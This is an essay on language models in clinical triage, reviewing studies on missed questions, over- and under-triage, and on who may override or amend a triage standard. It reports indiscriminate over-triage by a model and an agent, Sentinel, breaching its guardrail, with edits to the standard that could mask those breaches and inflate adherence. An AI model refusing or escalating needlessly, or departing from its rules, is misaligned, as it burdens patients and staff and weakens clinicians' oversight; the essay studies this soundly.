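In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (July 2026), Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues argued that nobody has yet shown that language models can safely triage patients with little or no clinician involvement. Their main concern is "reasoning from silence", which means recognising that a symptom may be missing from a conversation because nobody asked about it.

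Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds and was the worst of her life, which would suggest bleeding around the brain. The chatbot recommends routine follow-up without asking about either. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that a clinician with so little information would consider more diagnoses, investigate sooner and ask more questions. They blame training, which in their view rewards probable and helpful text but never teaches a model that missing a catastrophe is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

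Two of the cited studies support the concern. In 1,000 simulated headache consultations, when researchers cut the history to 20% of its full content, the share of cases that models identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the full text, but in fewer than 34.5% when participants described the problem themselves. That study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old.

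Later evidence partly contradicts the argument. The Claude agent in Vera Zúñiga's September study asked for missing facts and answered too early in only 0.2% of cases, or 2.7% when the simulated clinician was unreliable. However, it had a list of the facts the score needed, which the chatbot in the headache example did not. A written protocol supplies such a list, so the argument is stronger against a chatbot that works from memory than against a system that must settle every urgent question before it decides.

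The explanation based on training also looks too simple. In October, Janiszewski and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 without a guideline over-triaged 44% of cases and under-triaged 10%. A model that did not weigh missed emergencies more heavily than false alarms would probably not over-triage so much more often than it under-triaged. But this caution was indiscriminate, and Sivanathan and colleagues themselves warn that referring everyone does not solve the problem.

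Other recent studies support them. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested models on a benchmark built from 4,041 emergency department visits. The model sees what a clinician would know at the start, such as the main complaint and vital signs, and has to question a simulated patient for the rest. Models that were good at obtaining information were not consistently good at choosing the triage level. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* found the weakness its title describes, so a model might ask about chest pain, hear "yes" and still not raise the level enough. That failure can't occur if code derives the level from the answers.

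Better average results don't show that a tool is safe in every case either. Jia and colleagues found that OpenEvidence, which is meant for physicians, errs on the safe side, but in the chest pain study by Lutz and colleagues it under-triaged more patients than it over-triaged. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. A tool can bring about such an improvement and still make a few catastrophic misses, which are what Sivanathan and colleagues worry about.

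The evidence is more encouraging when a nurse makes the decision. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately with a learned triage tool. This is good evidence for using such a tool to advise nurses, which is compatible with the July argument.

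### Who may override the standard?

A service can restrict the direction in which a model departs from the standard, require a reason, or reserve every departure for a person.

| Arrangement | Woman who feels "off" | Caller whom the standard over-triages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model may only raise urgency | Model can move her up | Stays too high | Adds over-triage |
| Model may depart either way with a logged reason | Model can move her up or down | Model can move the caller down | A persuasive reason can hide a bad decision |
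| Model must refer the case to a person | Nurse decides | Nurse decides | Delay and staff time |

Letting the model only raise urgency protects patients from its worst mistakes, but it can cause many unnecessary escalations. Suppose a standard under-triages 30 of 1,000 callers, and the model raises the urgency of 20 of them and 97 of the other 970. The model then makes about five unnecessary escalations for each under-triaged patient it catches, which is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. A model that can only raise urgency also can't correct over-triage, which, according to Basu, made up 28.9 of the 32.2 percentage points of error in the study by Sax and colleagues.

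A logged reason is useful if it states a fact that a reviewer can check, such as "left intensive care six days ago". A reviewer would learn nothing from "clinical judgment". Even a checkable reason may not be the actual cause of the model's decision, so a service should also count how often the model departs from the standard, in which direction, and for which groups of patients.

Referring cases to a nurse is practical if few cases need it. If the standard gave no answer for 1.6% of callers, as in the ALLMTS test, a service with 1,000 calls a day would refer 16. Referring every case that involves a word like "severe" could overwhelm the nurses. The nurse also has to judge each referred case independently. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which a model made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in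 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. A referral should therefore give the nurse the facts and the open question, but no suggested triage level.

Nurses at Dutch telephone triage services can overrule the computed urgency, but mostly do so only after consulting a supervising doctor, according to *Call Characteristics of Patients Suspected of Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or Stroke*. For a model, the most defensible approach is to let it raise urgency with a logged reason, leave every reduction to a person, and have it refer cases in which the standard gives no answer or an emergency question remains unanswered.

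### Who should amend the standard?

If the same kind of departure keeps proving right, the standard probably needs a new rule. The clinicians who own the standard, at a publisher or the hospital, should decide whether to add one. The system's developers can supply the cases, but they have an interest in making their agent look right.

Patient outcomes are the best evidence of whether a triage standard works. *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) noted that the Netherlands Triage Standard was widely used although nobody had validated it against clinical outcomes. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* describes the standard as currently based on expert opinion, and proposes using outcomes to find new predictors for future versions.

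Suppose a model raised the urgency of 40 patients who felt "off" after a recent stay in intensive care, and 6 of them turned out to be seriously ill. That is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. A hospital that escalates at a 5% risk would have good grounds for a new rule if the 40 are typical. But the model may have picked the sickest patients, so the standard's owners should also check similar patients whose urgency it did not raise. If only 1% of those were seriously ill, a rule that covers everyone recently in intensive care would be too broad.

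Editors risk rewriting the standard to match the agent. Sentinel's reasons for escalating often included a lack of recent contact with the patient. If an editor made two weeks without contact a sufficient reason for an "urgent" rating, some apparent breaches of the guardrail would count as correct decisions. Measured adherence would rise even though the agent's behaviour and the patients' outcomes had not changed. The standard would then describe how one model behaves, and the hospital could no longer use it to judge that model or its replacement independently.

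Reviewers can reduce this risk by judging disputed cases from the record alone. The physicians who reviewed Sentinel's largest disagreements for Kim and colleagues did not do this. The hospital should also keep scoring the agent against the old version of the standard on a fixed set of cases. Otherwise, a rise in adherence caused by the new wording could look like an improvement in the agent.
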